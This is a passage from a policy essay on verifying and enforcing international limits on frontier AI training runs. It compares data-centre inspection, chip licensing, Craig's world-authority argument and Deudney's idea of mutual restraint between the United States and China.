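Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: making sure monitored data centres follow the rules, getting all new chips into monitored data centres, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. Inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. If they were still unsure, they could have the hardware switched off or, as a last resort, shut down the whole facility.

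Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the computing power needed for training falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand of these chips, running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 34 times the level at which Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, that licensing might begin.

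If the number of chips needed for a given training run keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a run that needs 80,000 chips today will need 10,000 in two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers may learn to combine many small clusters for one large run. Sales records can help show who owns the chips, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

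If the host refused to comply, inspectors would know about the run from the start and could report that it lacked approval, but they could not cut the power if the host's police guarded the switch. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically possible and do not address sovereignty. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009, and nobody forced it to take them back.

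Inspections would still give other countries time to respond. If the host expelled the inspectors in the second month of a six-month training run, those countries would have about four months. But governments would have to decide how to respond. The IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

Some recent proposals would build such a system gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation with an international AI agency, an agreement on chips and an American-led alliance that would carry out frontier training runs. The alliance would reduce the number of possible hosts, but countries outside it would have no way to stop its own runs. Beijing would be unlikely to welcome this arrangement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses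 the language of Chinese diplomacy, calls for the UN to be at the centre and criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques".

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues extend the principles of American federalism to the world. Countries would coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility through treaties and standards bodies, and keep different policies on other matters. In general, they want central bodies to be "lean and high-authority". But treaties among sovereign states seldom create bodies with much authority. If an American state refused to halt a training run, a federal court could order it to comply and federal officers could eventually enforce the order, whereas only other countries could act against a country that refused.

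### The enforcement dilemma

A common core strong enough to stop any state would need more force than the strongest state has, which would make it close to the world authority it was meant to avoid. A weaker core would be unable to stop some states, possibly including the most powerful one.

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig considers the same choice for nuclear weapons and prefers a world authority. A country that disarms has to be certain that its rivals have disarmed too. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was too weak. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could provide enough certainty.

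Craig also argues that rival powers would refuse any world government that one of them dominated. His plan therefore requires the great powers to compromise before they can create the state that would guarantee their safety. If they trusted each other enough to do that, they could probably make a weaker arrangement work too. Craig takes the danger of a world tyranny seriously but only says that people should think of ways to prevent it.

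### Restraint without a ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes an alternative to both anarchy and a world state. He calls it "negarchy", which Carnegie Council's review of the book explains as an order based on mutual restraint. He agrees that nuclear weapons make separate states unsafe. But a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would not need the armed forces that make ordinary states dangerous to their own people. States could bind each other through strong arms control institutions and keep power divided among them.

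For AI, the United States and China could admit each other's inspectors to their largest data centres and agree on limits for training runs. They could also give each other the means to stop a run. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include chips whose built-in software lets them run only with a licence. If the licence had to be renewed regularly with both governments' consent, either government could end a run by withholding consent. This would soon stop the host in the refusal case without an invasion.

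Either government could abuse this power by switching off its rival's data centres in a crisis, so the approval would have to cover only the largest training runs and leave hospitals, banks and armies alone. Millions of chips already in use would need other controls.

Craig's main objection is that somebody has to run the institutions. He argues that the United States would in practice lead Deudney's order, so Russia and China would reject it, and the members would have to stay armed against them. This objection is strong against Deudney's later work with John Ikenberry, which calls for using American power to spread liberal democracy, but weaker against a bargain in which the United States and China have equal rights to inspect and stop each other.

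Rivals have accepted such bargains before, and mutual restraint can last for decades without a ruler, but nobody can guarantee that it will. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles between them, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. The early American union, Deudney's model of states restraining each other, broke down in civil war in 1861.

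Mutual restraint is currently easier to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons. Craig stresses that even a few hidden missiles can be decisive, whereas the largest AI training runs still need data centres that satellites can see. This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper, so an agreement would probably be easier to check now than in a few years.

Mutual restraint would require the United States to let Chinese inspectors into private data centres and give up the chance of a decisive lead. China would have to open its own data centres and accept limits while it was still behind. Both would have to prevent third countries from training the models that the two had agreed not to train. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes nuclear powers as averse even to balanced restraint, because adversaries are reluctant to compromise at home and abroad. An AI bargain would have to overcome the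 same reluctance.

### A narrow core that its members enforce

Another answer is to give the core very few tasks and no force of its own. It would maintain a short list of bans, verify compliance and declare when a country had broken the rules. Its members would then enforce the decision by withholding chips, market access and investment. Such a core could not easily become tyrannical, because its members could refuse to enforce its decisions.

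For the same reason, the core would work well against a small host but badly against a great power. If the United States were the host, Taiwan could in theory stop making chips for it, and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines. But Taiwan depends on American military support, so it would be very unlikely to try.

A narrow core would require the United States to base chip exports on a country's conduct rather than on rivalry. In Trager and colleagues' plan, a country probably needs certification to receive chips, but certification does not guarantee that it will. China could therefore meet every standard and still get none, which would leave it little reason to join. Washington would also have to accept findings against American developers and give up using safety rules to hold back competitors.

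China would have to let outsiders verify its largest training runs, including military ones if the core was to cover them. It would also have to stop its developers from publishing the few most dangerous models, although cheap open models are an important part of its diplomacy. In return, it would need a reliable supply of chips and a real share in writing the standards. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI body could do the same for those most advanced in AI.

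The two governments have a selfish reason to agree on part of this. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the Security Council all want to prevent global catastrophes and to keep smaller groups from threatening them, for instance with open-weight models. A ban on releasing the most dangerous models would protect both countries from terrorists without deciding which of them leads in AI. The two governments would find it much harder to agree on a limit on their own training runs. If one of them hosted a dangerous training run, the other members could warn the world and perhaps delay it, but only the host's own government could reliably stop it.
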